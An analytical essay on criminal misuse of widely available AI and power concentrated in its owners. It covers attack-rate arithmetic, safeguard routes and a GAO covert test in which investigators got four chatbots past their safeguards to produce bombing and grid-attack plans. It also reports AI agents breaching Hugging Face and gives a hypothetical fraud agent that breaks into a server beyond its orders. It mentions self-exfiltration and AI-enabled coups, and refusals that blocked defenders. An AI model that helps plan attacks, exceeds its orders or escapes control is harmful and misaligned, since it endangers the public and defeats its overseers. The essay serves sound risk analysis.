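# Criminal misuse of widely available AI and the concentration of power in its private owners

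## The two dangers and the terms needed to discuss them

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering scientific questions. Their spread has raised two worries. The first is that almost anybody can use the publicly available systems, including people who want to hurt others. The second is that a handful of private companies own the strongest systems, which could give those companies power that courts, parliaments and rivals cannot check. Both worries concern *advanced AI*, meaning systems near the current limit of capability that can carry out long tasks with little human help, and *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

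The worry about attackers is already based on real cases. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive, and alleged that the teenager had used AI in the possible planning. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. The count shows that would-be attackers use chatbots, but it is harder to tell how much the chatbots helped them, and few details of the Montreal case are public.

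So far, the worry about owners rests on a scenario. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) imagine the head of a company who has sole access to AI systems better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Past plotters needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. This one could hand the work to millions of copies of a model. An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI replaces the human helpers a coup would otherwise need. Davidson and colleagues were writing in April 2025 about systems far more capable than those of the time. The contrast with Montreal is that an owner gains from having sole access to a system, whereas a lone attacker gains from one that everyone can use.

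### Who intends the harm

In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort the ways AI could do severe damage by which actor, if any, has bad intent. They do this because stopping a hostile user from getting access to a capable model takes different tools from stopping the model itself from working against its makers. The same distinction separates most of the terms needed here. The hacker and power grid examples in the table are theirs.

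| Term | Who intends the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person who uses the AI system | A hacker gets a model's help to attack critical infrastructure |
| Loss of control | No person: the system acts against its developers' or users' intentions, and people cannot correct it | An agent copies itself to outside computers and nobody can shut it down |
| Accident | Nobody | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout |
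| Concentration of power | Sometimes the people who gain the power, sometimes nobody | A few companies come to control services that governments depend on and cannot inspect |

Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's wishes. This definition excludes harm the developer intends, so it would not cover a company head who turned the company's own model against the public. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines misuse more broadly, roughly as using something to cause harm on purpose, and that definition is more useful here.

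It covers both large actors and *small actors* (an individual, gang, cult or cell without the resources of a state or large company). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, treats "misuse for destruction" by individuals and small groups as one risk and "misuse for seizing power", mostly by larger and more established actors, as another. His list of those larger actors starts with the Chinese Communist Party and ends with AI companies, which he calls "somewhat awkward" to include as the chief executive of one. The companies have data centres, the best models and the most expertise. The main things they lack are a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

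Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. In September the UN Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body set up by the General Assembly, used a lower bar, that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced its study of a real breach that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach involved all three conditions that researchers had long said could together bring about loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to act on it, and surroundings that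 let the system do so.

People stopped the breach, so it does not meet the February definition, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control. But it is hard to repeat the February judgement about current systems without taking the breach into account. (Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel.) The separate term *misalignment*, as in the "misaligned goal", means an AI system's tendency to act against human intentions, whether or not anyone can still stop it.

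Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations gain control over others and existing institutions cannot check that control. The term fits the intent test badly because it describes a result, which could come from misuse or from ordinary commercial success. Even in the coup scenario, Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotter starts out wanting much less power, and may sincerely believe that holding back would lead to catastrophe.

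### A fraud agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose a fraudster tells an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer with little supervision, to email false invoices to fifty small firms. The agent sends them, then breaks into one firm's server and copies the payroll records, though the fraudster never asked it to.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who run them, classifies the harm agents do by whether the operator is benign or malicious. By that classification, everything here is abuse, including the break-in. This seems a sensible rule for deciding whom to prosecute, but it hides the fact that the agent might also have broken in for an honest operator who wanted help with real invoices.

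*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) draws a finer distinction, between an agent whose objective has changed and one that has taken a single action beyond what its objective allows. The paper's example is an agent that is told to fix a storage overflow and deletes a live database. If the agent is still trying to free up space, it has taken one action well beyond what its objective allows, but if it now aims to destroy data, its objective has changed. In the fraud case, an agent that copied payroll records to make its invoices more convincing is still pursuing the fraudster's objective, while an agent that began renting computers with the takings to keep itself running is pursuing a different one.

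*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes misuse and misalignment as distinct mechanisms that can occur together, so it makes more sense to classify each act separately than to classify the whole episode. The invoices are misuse because the agent was following criminal orders. The break-in looks like misalignment, and it becomes loss of control if neither the fraudster nor anyone else can stop the agent.

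A judgment about intent can hardly be firmer than "looks like". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. The fraudster did not tell the agent to copy payroll records but may be delighted to have them, and would have good reason to blame the agent after an arrest. Sorting cases by intent is more useful for choosing defences than for establishing what happened.

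Shah and colleagues use it that way. They say that their areas overlap, and their mixed example runs in the opposite direction, with a misaligned system recruiting a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. They advise applying the defences for both areas. Davidson and colleagues describe the largest version of this mixture, a coup whose leader relies on AI systems that only appear loyal and later take power themselves.

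### Access, safeguards and uplift

How people can respond to the fraud agent depends heavily on where its model runs. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can watch, restrict or withdraw its use. Governments can also pressure the provider. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", because the US government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their ability to attack computer systems.

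An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall it, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. They also credit these models with large benefits for research and business, above all for people with few resources.

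*Safeguards* are measures meant to stop harmful use. Shah and colleagues combine several of them. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run software that looks for signs of abuse, limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users and guard the weights against theft. Providers can also ban accounts. Most of these safeguards work only when users reach the model through a provider. Once the weights are public, only the trained refusals remain. Hosted models do not refuse reliably either. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid.

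*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with ordinary sources such as web search. An uplift study measures it by comparing people who have the system with people who have only, say, the internet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a user's effective capability as a function of what the user can do unaided, what the AI system can do, and what outside access the two have. The function is qualitative, and the paper does not assume that AI always helps. It explains why a frightening transcript is weak evidence that a chatbot has made someone more dangerous. Instructions give little uplift if the user is a novice who cannot carry them out or an expert who already knew them.

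Defenders use these models as well. The *offence–defence balance* describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, and it can differ between fields. In software security, a model that finds flaws helps whichever side finds them first.

### From Bill Joy's essay to the three categories of 2026

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, set out most of this, including the attacker, the runaway machine and the owner, before any of the systems existed. Bill Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker. His essay, published in *Wired* magazine, warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" within reach of individuals and small groups, without large facilities or rare materials. Joy also quoted at length from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs had killed three people, because the passage seemed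 to have some merit despite its author. The passage describes two futures for a world of intelligent machines. In one, people come to depend on the machines so completely that they cannot switch them off, which Bengio and colleagues would now call passive loss of control. In the other, control stays with "a tiny elite" of humans.

Later work took the worries up separately. In 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues surveyed malicious uses of AI in digital, physical and political life. In November 2023 the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, issued a declaration that named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as dangers of the most capable systems, and they commissioned the report series that Bengio chairs. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, in February 2026, has three categories:

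- malicious use, which takes in criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of control
- systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI across society and cover effects on jobs and on people's autonomy

The 2026 edition has no separate heading for concentration of power, although the Indian technology minister mentions it in the foreword. The Montreal teenager would clearly fall under malicious use, but no chapter covers the company head. Amodei's essay, published a month earlier, devotes a whole chapter to the seizure of power.

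### The position in December 2026

Bengio and colleagues estimated that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, and the number has since passed a billion. The best open-weight models are capable and trail the best hosted ones by some months. The strongest models are not available to anyone outside the companies that built them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Many employees doubt that anyone can release such models safely, and staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

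Keeping the most powerful models unreleased would keep them away from people like the suspect in Montreal, but it would also give a few executives sole use of the strongest tools in existence, which is where the coup scenario begins. It wouldn't deal with loss of control either, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face breach. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Publishing the weights would stop any company from keeping the model to itself, but the company could not then take it back from a criminal.

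Amodei writes of dangers from many directions, some of them "in tension with others". We still need to determine whether any set of measures can reduce both criminal misuse and the concentration of power, or whether each step against criminals must strengthen AI's private owners.

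## How wider access raises the number of possible attackers

Few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and few people would know how. So far hardly anyone has belonged to both groups. One of Theodore Kaczynski's bombs gravely injured a friend of Joy, who counted it as luck that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Amodei read that essay when it appeared in 2000, and in January 2026 rebuilt its argument around AI. It has four steps:

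1. Causing great harm takes both a motive and the ability.
2. At present one person rarely has both.
3. AI gives ability to people who already have the motive.
4. So attacks become likelier as more people get access to capable AI.

An attacker needs both motive and ability. Building nuclear weapons required not only knowledge but also raw materials that almost nobody could get, while the technologies Joy feared would require only knowledge. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so a small release could grow. If an attacker lacks only knowledge, a machine that supplies it makes the attack possible.

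AI that gives more people the knowledge to carry out an attack doesn't remove the other barriers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, an American designer of nuclear weapons, knew of a crude bomb so simple that he refused to describe it. Someone who learned the design from a chatbot would still need plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

Amodei goes further than Joy on the rarity of people with both motive and ability, suggesting that the two may be negatively correlated. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. There are exceptions. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried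 and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola, although Seiichi Endo, who led the work, had trained in virology at Kyoto University.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is a problem for this view. Amodei answers that people who succeed at a difficult attack must be capable, whatever the wider pool of would-be killers looks like. School shootings take little skill, and people with little skill commit them. This answer is reasonable for difficult attacks, but it would not explain an excess of graduates among people who commit crude ones.

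The claim about AI is that a "disturbed loner" could reach the level of a trained virologist by following a model's guidance. This would not require AI that surpasses people at everything. Before ChatGPT was released, Sotos (2021) argued in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that the nearer danger was a malicious person working with software that beats humans at only one or two tasks.

The same reasoning explains why Amodei worries about small actors causing destruction and large ones seizing power. An actor has to overcome everybody else to seize power, but only has to find a harm that is easier to cause than to prevent to destroy something, so the number of people who might try matters most for destruction.

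### The arithmetic

The whole argument fits in one line:

λ = N × m × a × s

Here λ (lambda) is the expected number of successful attacks a year, N is the number of people with access to the AI system, and m is the share of them who have the motive. The share of those motivated people who can carry out the attack is a, and s is the number of successful attacks a year for each person who is both able and motivated. If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718.

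The variable a is the share of able people among the motivated, not among the public. If Amodei is right about the negative correlation, a starts out lower than the share among the public, so AI has more room to raise it.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1 billion people have access to AI and 1 in 10 million of them wants to commit a mass killing, which makes 100 people. Each person who is both motivated and able carries out one successful attack every twenty years on average, so s is 0.05. AI changes only the share of the 100 who are able, raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

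| Invented case | a | s | Attacks expected in ten years | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| After AI helps | 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 5 | about 99% |
| AI helps, but attackers succeed a tenth as often | 1 in 10 | 0.005 | 0.5 | about 39% |

In this example, the same 100 people want to kill and are no more violent than before, but the ten-year chance still rises from about 5% to about 99%. Better defences or clumsier attackers might cut s tenfold, which would lower the chance to about 39%, still far above the original 5%.

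The formula also shows roughly which measures could matter. Safeguards lower a, while police work and defences such as vaccines lower s. Limiting a model to 10,000 vetted users would cut N by a factor of 100,000. It is hard to think of another measure with as large an effect, but this one would also leave very few people with access to the strongest tools.

Sotos (2017) published a similar calculation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, estimating how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members are able to end it. If E people have the means and each has a yearly chance P of using them, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). For small P, this is approximately e^(−EPy), the same curve as above, and the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by E × P. In the 2021 paper, Sotos calculated a median of 231 years for 3,000 capable molecular biologists,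 each with a one-in-a-million chance a year, and 23 years for 30,000.

These alarming figures depend entirely on E. As a stand-in for E, Sotos counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found roughly 180,000 with five papers or more. With that number and the same one-in-a-million chance, the median drops below four years. Sotos was estimating how many people could exploit a catastrophic technique that nobody had yet described, so the fact that civilisation has already lasted longer than four years doesn't refute the model. But the model can't forecast anything until somebody knows how many people have the means.

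### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

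Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A government might have banned nuclear physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason until some of them worked it out. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might have tried to confiscate the world's glass. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity,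 under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

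- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody abhors.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom describes several routes to it, including arms races and accidents, but only the "easy nukes" route concerns small actors.

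The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, fairly weak nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If in a year the same five people could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would end within a few years. The value of λ could be the same in both cases, because it measures how often attacks succeed and doesn't count how many people each one kills.

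Bostrom argues that it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that somebody would act. There is some small chance that a randomly chosen person would destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, and these chances add up across billions of people. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual".

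Bostrom also thinks that halving this group would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. It might let one person kill a million people, or 10 million, or everyone, and he treats each of these steps as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to ruin civilisation is therefore just as uncertain. Halving the number available makes a difference only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. The range from a million deaths to the whole of humanity spans about four factors of ten, and a halving covers three-tenths of one factor, or roughly 7% of the range.

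Bostrom regards the hypothesis as open and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear.

Nielsen isn't convinced by one possible defense of the friendly view, that nature would have stumbled on a simple recipe for ruin by now if one existed. Random processes have tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person with a good theory knows where to look. Experts in the old technology may also misjudge what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

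The argument about ability and motive does not depend on a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people would be horrific but would fall far below his threshold for devastation. The argument is easily confused with the stronger claim about black balls, but it could hardly justify near-total surveillance, which Bostrom offers as a remedy for a world in which civilisation is at stake.

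### What nobody knows, and what independence hides

Only one of the four inputs, N, is roughly known. It includes a billion or more users, but many of them have models that would be little help to a killer.

There are only guesses for m, and the two given here are not based on counts of people. Using Bostrom's guess of one in a million in the "before" case above, instead of one in 10 million, raises the ten-year chance from 5% to 39%, even without any effect from AI. Sotos mentions an earlier model by a researcher named Cooper, in which everyone on Earth has the means and each person has a one-in-10-million chance per year of using them. That chance corresponds to m × s and is twenty times the figure in the invented example.

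Laboratory trials with novices can measure part of a. There is almost no evidence about s, because so few people have attempted this sort of attack.

If m, a and s could each be wrong by a factor of ten, λ could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.5. Calculating the chance of at least one attack over ten years for each value, then averaging the two chances, gives 52%. Averaging the two values of λ first gives 92%, which is too high because beyond a certain point extra expected attacks add almost nothing to the chance of at least one.

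The independence assumption is weaker than it looks because killers copy each other. Amodei notes that serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings later became more common while serial killing declined. No new technology explains the change, which he calls a "grotesque sort of fad". Bostrom likewise expects the first nuclear attack by an individual to put the idea into everybody's head. If they are right, m is not constant and could stay near zero for years, then jump within a week of the first successful attack. A formula that roughly predicts the time until the first attack would then badly underestimate the attacks that follow.

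The error can also go the other way. Suppose the five attacks expected in the table's middle row usually come as a single cluster of one original and four copies. The average is still five per decade, but the chance of at least one attack in a decade drops from 99% to about 63%.

AI also makes it possible for many attackers to gain or lose an ability at the same time. Someone who finds a way around a model's refusals (a "jailbreak") can post it online, and thousands of people can then misuse the model that same afternoon. The provider can block the jailbreak for all of them at once by fixing the flaw, as long as the model runs on the provider's own computers.

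*a* and *s* are also linked. The people who become able to attack only because of AI could not, by assumption, have managed alone, so they will probably fail more often than someone like Kaczynski would. The middle row multiplies *a* by 100 but holds *s* fixed, so it probably overstates how often attackers would succeed.

### Does AI supply what attackers lack?

When Anthropic began to talk about biological risks in 2023, sceptics replied that everything a model could provide to a terrorist was already on Google. Amodei says this was never true. Genomes are freely available, but certain key steps and much of the practical know-how are not, and he says that by the end of 2023 models clearly provided more than Google on some steps.

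The sceptics then argued that models offered theory but could not help anyone through a whole project. Amodei replied that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He added in January 2026 that models without safeguards were probably close to letting someone with a degree in engineering or a science other than biology complete the entire process.

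In the invented example, doubling or tripling the odds of success would raise the ten-year chance from 5% to about 10% or 14%. That increase is worth spending money to prevent, but it is far smaller than the jump to 99%. The larger jump would require AI to turn large numbers of hopeless attackers into competent ones, which Amodei says in the second statement is near. The measurement supports the smaller claim much better than the larger one, and it comes from a company assessing its own products. However, both statements concern models that newer ones have since overtaken.

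A better objection is that practical skill matters more than information. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* draws on research into how terrorist groups learn. Brian Jackson distinguishes explicit knowledge, such as a manual for a 3D-printed gun, from tacit knowledge, which comes from having designed, printed and tested guns. In Michael Kenney's view, practical experience is far more valuable, which is why groups learn by doing.

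The Islamic State's engineers in Iraq and Syria made its car bombs steadily more lethal by trial and error. The bombs got worse towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers were dead. Losing them would have mattered much less if written instructions had been enough to replace their experience.

Amodei replies that a model, unlike a manual, can act like technical support, walking an ordinary person through a process over weeks or months and helping to fix whatever goes wrong. This meets part of the objection, because much of what experts call experience is recognising a fault and knowing what to try next. But technical support works best when the customer can describe the problem, and a beginner in a laboratory may not notice that something has gone wrong.

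A user's lack of hands-on skill does not matter in computer crime, because an AI agent can do the work itself. It is still a major obstacle to attacks that require growing, mixing or building something.

### Would they use it?

Even if AI enables many more people to build complex weapons, they might still prefer simpler ones. Broekaert and Clarke cite Audrey Kurth Cronin, who finds that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. In the 1970s, for instance, the Provisional IRA timed bombs with a small Swiss device made to remind drivers when their parking ran out. A weapon that takes months of laboratory work is unattractive by this standard, even with AI's help.

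Terrorists' preference for simple tools is a reason to expect them to use AI, mostly for simple tasks, because a chatbot is cheap, simple and available to anyone. Attackers do adopt new consumer products that are easy to use. The man who drove into a New Year's crowd in New Orleans in 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses and rented an electric truck through a peer-to-peer service.

Broekaert and Clarke also warn against being reassured by early failures. They describe a typical pattern in which a group experiments badly, refines the technique as the commercial product improves, then succeeds, and only then faces serious countermeasures. This is persuasive for an organisation that survives its mistakes and passes on the lessons, but less so for a loner, who may get only one attempt. Overall, Broekaert and Clarke judge that AI makes the worst cases more severe and more likely ones,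 such as propaganda and planning, only moderately more severe, although small gains in efficiency can add up.

Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that the attackers' temperament may keep them from using AI for a biological attack. The people who would gain most from AI are unskilled and disturbed, and their behaviour is hard to predict. A biological attack might well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and would not appeal to someone with military fantasies. It could also take months of work, and most such people may not have the patience for that, even with a model guiding every step.

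He still thinks this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and some terrorists are extremely patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were. Advances in biology might one day allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would let attackers choose their victims and create a new motive. The wish to kill as many people as possible may be rare, but "it only has to materialize once".

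The two sides disagree about m and s, the inputs with the least evidence behind them. In the invented example, with ten able and motivated people, impatience would have to cut s from one successful attack per person every 20 years to one every 2,000 years before the ten-year chance of a successful attack returned to 5%. Impatience might conceivably have that large an effect among loners, but this is much harder to believe of organised groups. Amodei would himself bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the risk that builds up across millions of people over a few years.

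## How criminals obtain capable models and how well safeguards stop them

An AI company can influence who uses its models and what the models will do for them, but it can do little about how many people want to kill or steal. How much influence it has depends on which of four main routes a criminal took to get access to the model.

| Route | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop |
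|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Every request and reply, plus sign-up and payment details | A single reply or the whole account |
| Stolen or resold account | Every request and reply, but under somebody else's name | The account, once somebody notices |
| Criminal service built on another firm's model | Requests from many criminals, mixed together under the service's accounts | All of those criminals at once, until the service finds new accounts |
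| Open-weight model run privately | Nothing | Nothing |

The simplest way for criminals to get access to a capable model is to open an ordinary account, which many chatbots offer for free. The provider then has a complete record of what the user asked, but it can't tell whether a user who claims to be a chemistry teacher is one.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys are sold on the criminal market. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model and identifies the customer to bill. When a criminal uses a stolen account, the provider has the victim's name on record, not the criminal's. If a stolen key belongs to a software firm, the thief's requests for code may look much like the firm's own. The victim may notice the theft before the provider does, when the bill arrives.

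Criminals can also pay someone else to get around the safeguards. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which covers the underground market at the close of 2025, found that sellers still advertised their own "uncensored" models but mostly sold jailbroken access to commercial ones. Trend Micro sells protection against these criminals, so it has a reason to make the market look busy. But this finding makes the sellers look less capable than they claim, and the company did not expect criminal AI to "explode" in 2026.

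Criminals used commercial models even though they could download others for free, most likely because the commercial ones were better or easier to run. The free models have improved a lot in the year since.

Users who run an open-weight model privately can also remove its safeguards. Their main obstacle is hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), is far too big for a home computer. Smaller models can run on one, and in 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less on several tests. People without the hardware can use a company that hosts open-weight models for customers. That company could choose to monitor and ban users, as the original developer would have done.

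Some actors try to copy a hosted model. A misuse report from Anthropic described a covert, "industrial-scale" campaign to extract one model's capabilities and reproduce them in another. According to WDBO, it was the only case in the report that involved the company's newer and more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. The stricter safeguards on those models may have worked, the other offenders may not have needed anything so powerful, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

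### Safeguards on a hosted model and what they cost

The safeguards on a hosted model act at different stages. Access limits apply before a conversation starts. During the conversation, the model can refuse requests it was trained to reject, and a separate program, called a classifier or filter, may also check each request or draft reply and block it. Later, the provider can look for patterns across several conversations and ban accounts.

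Refusals, filters and monitoring fail in different ways. A refusal depends on how the model interprets a conversation that the user is steering. A filter has a narrower job, since it only has to detect forbidden content and not also help the user. Monitoring can catch a project whose individual messages look innocent, but it may do so too late.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, distinguishes the safety trained into a model's weights, which every product built on the model inherits, from the protections added to each product. It tested four popular chatbots with long hostile conversations. The policy memo from its *Online Harms AI Audit* describes an attack that one product refused almost every time and another answered about two times in three, a fortyfold gap. This gives a persistent user good reason to try other products when one refuses.

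Amodei puts the cost of Anthropic's filters against biological weapons alone at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. Hardly any customers would notice if such a filter disappeared, so a company in a price war has a constant incentive to remove it.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose 100 of a company's 1 billion users are would-be killers, and its monitoring system flags 99 of them along with one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people, and only about one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. Banning everyone flagged would be unjust to nearly all of them, and investigating them all would require the company to read a great many private conversations.

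Refusals can also hinder defenders. The company that OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer of 2026 had to turn to a Chinese model because American ones refused too much to be useful, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). This suggests that stricter refusals are not always safer. The letter also criticises the bluntest safeguard, withdrawing a model from everyone, and argues for more predictable rules. After the US government had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended on 12 June, the share price of a Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled, although a share price is weak evidence of where customers went.

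### The covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, got chatbots to help plan a bombing and an attack on the power grid. GAO released the results in November. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers the four chatbots that Americans used most: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

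With the help of experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a home-made bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled them A to D, without revealing which was which. Investigators tested each chatbot only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

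In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on free accounts and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. Their first prompts, prepared from published research, failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, and GAO says the techniques that worked were common. They planned to give up on any chatbot that had produced nothing feasible after 24 working hours, but each one produced an attack plan in under 12.

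Both bomb plans named a city, a building, and an exact date and time. The grid plans named particular substations, and one suggested only a season for the attack. GAO investigators then checked as much as they safely could. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and looked into whether buying the materials would alert the authorities.

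The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan misplaced roads and that investigators found high walls that would have hidden the targets in another plan. GAO still judged all four viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out a plan based on the information, not that the attack would succeed. Nobody built a device, and GAO did not verify every step.

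Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, but some reacted only after the investigators had their plans. One company suspended the investigators' account after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies from the test and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, but GAO still got a viable plan out of the conversation. Both results can be true because a plan can consist mostly of replies that look acceptable individually, and because OpenAI was grading against its own rules. This is a good reason to distrust any safety score based on the number of refusals rather than on what the user ends up with.

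The companies mostly replied that they had improved their products since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. These answers are reasonable, but only repeating the test would show whether the new safeguards work better. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings on AI risks in January.

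The test shows that safeguards on the most popular chatbots could fail against a patient person with ordinary accounts. GAO ran it only once per chatbot, so it can't establish how often they fail. GAO also didn't compare its investigators with a second team that had only a search engine, so it didn't measure uplift in the strict sense.

GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, AI mainly saved time. This would weaken the argument that disturbed loners lack the patience for a complicated attack, since twelve hours of typing takes much less patience than several months of reading. But a chatbot can't shorten the time they need to get materials and build something without arousing suspicion.

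Some real attackers would give up or get scared when a chatbot first refused, while the federal investigators had no reason to fear arrest and were being paid to continue. However, the investigators stopped once they had a feasible plan, and a real attacker could spend weeks correcting it.

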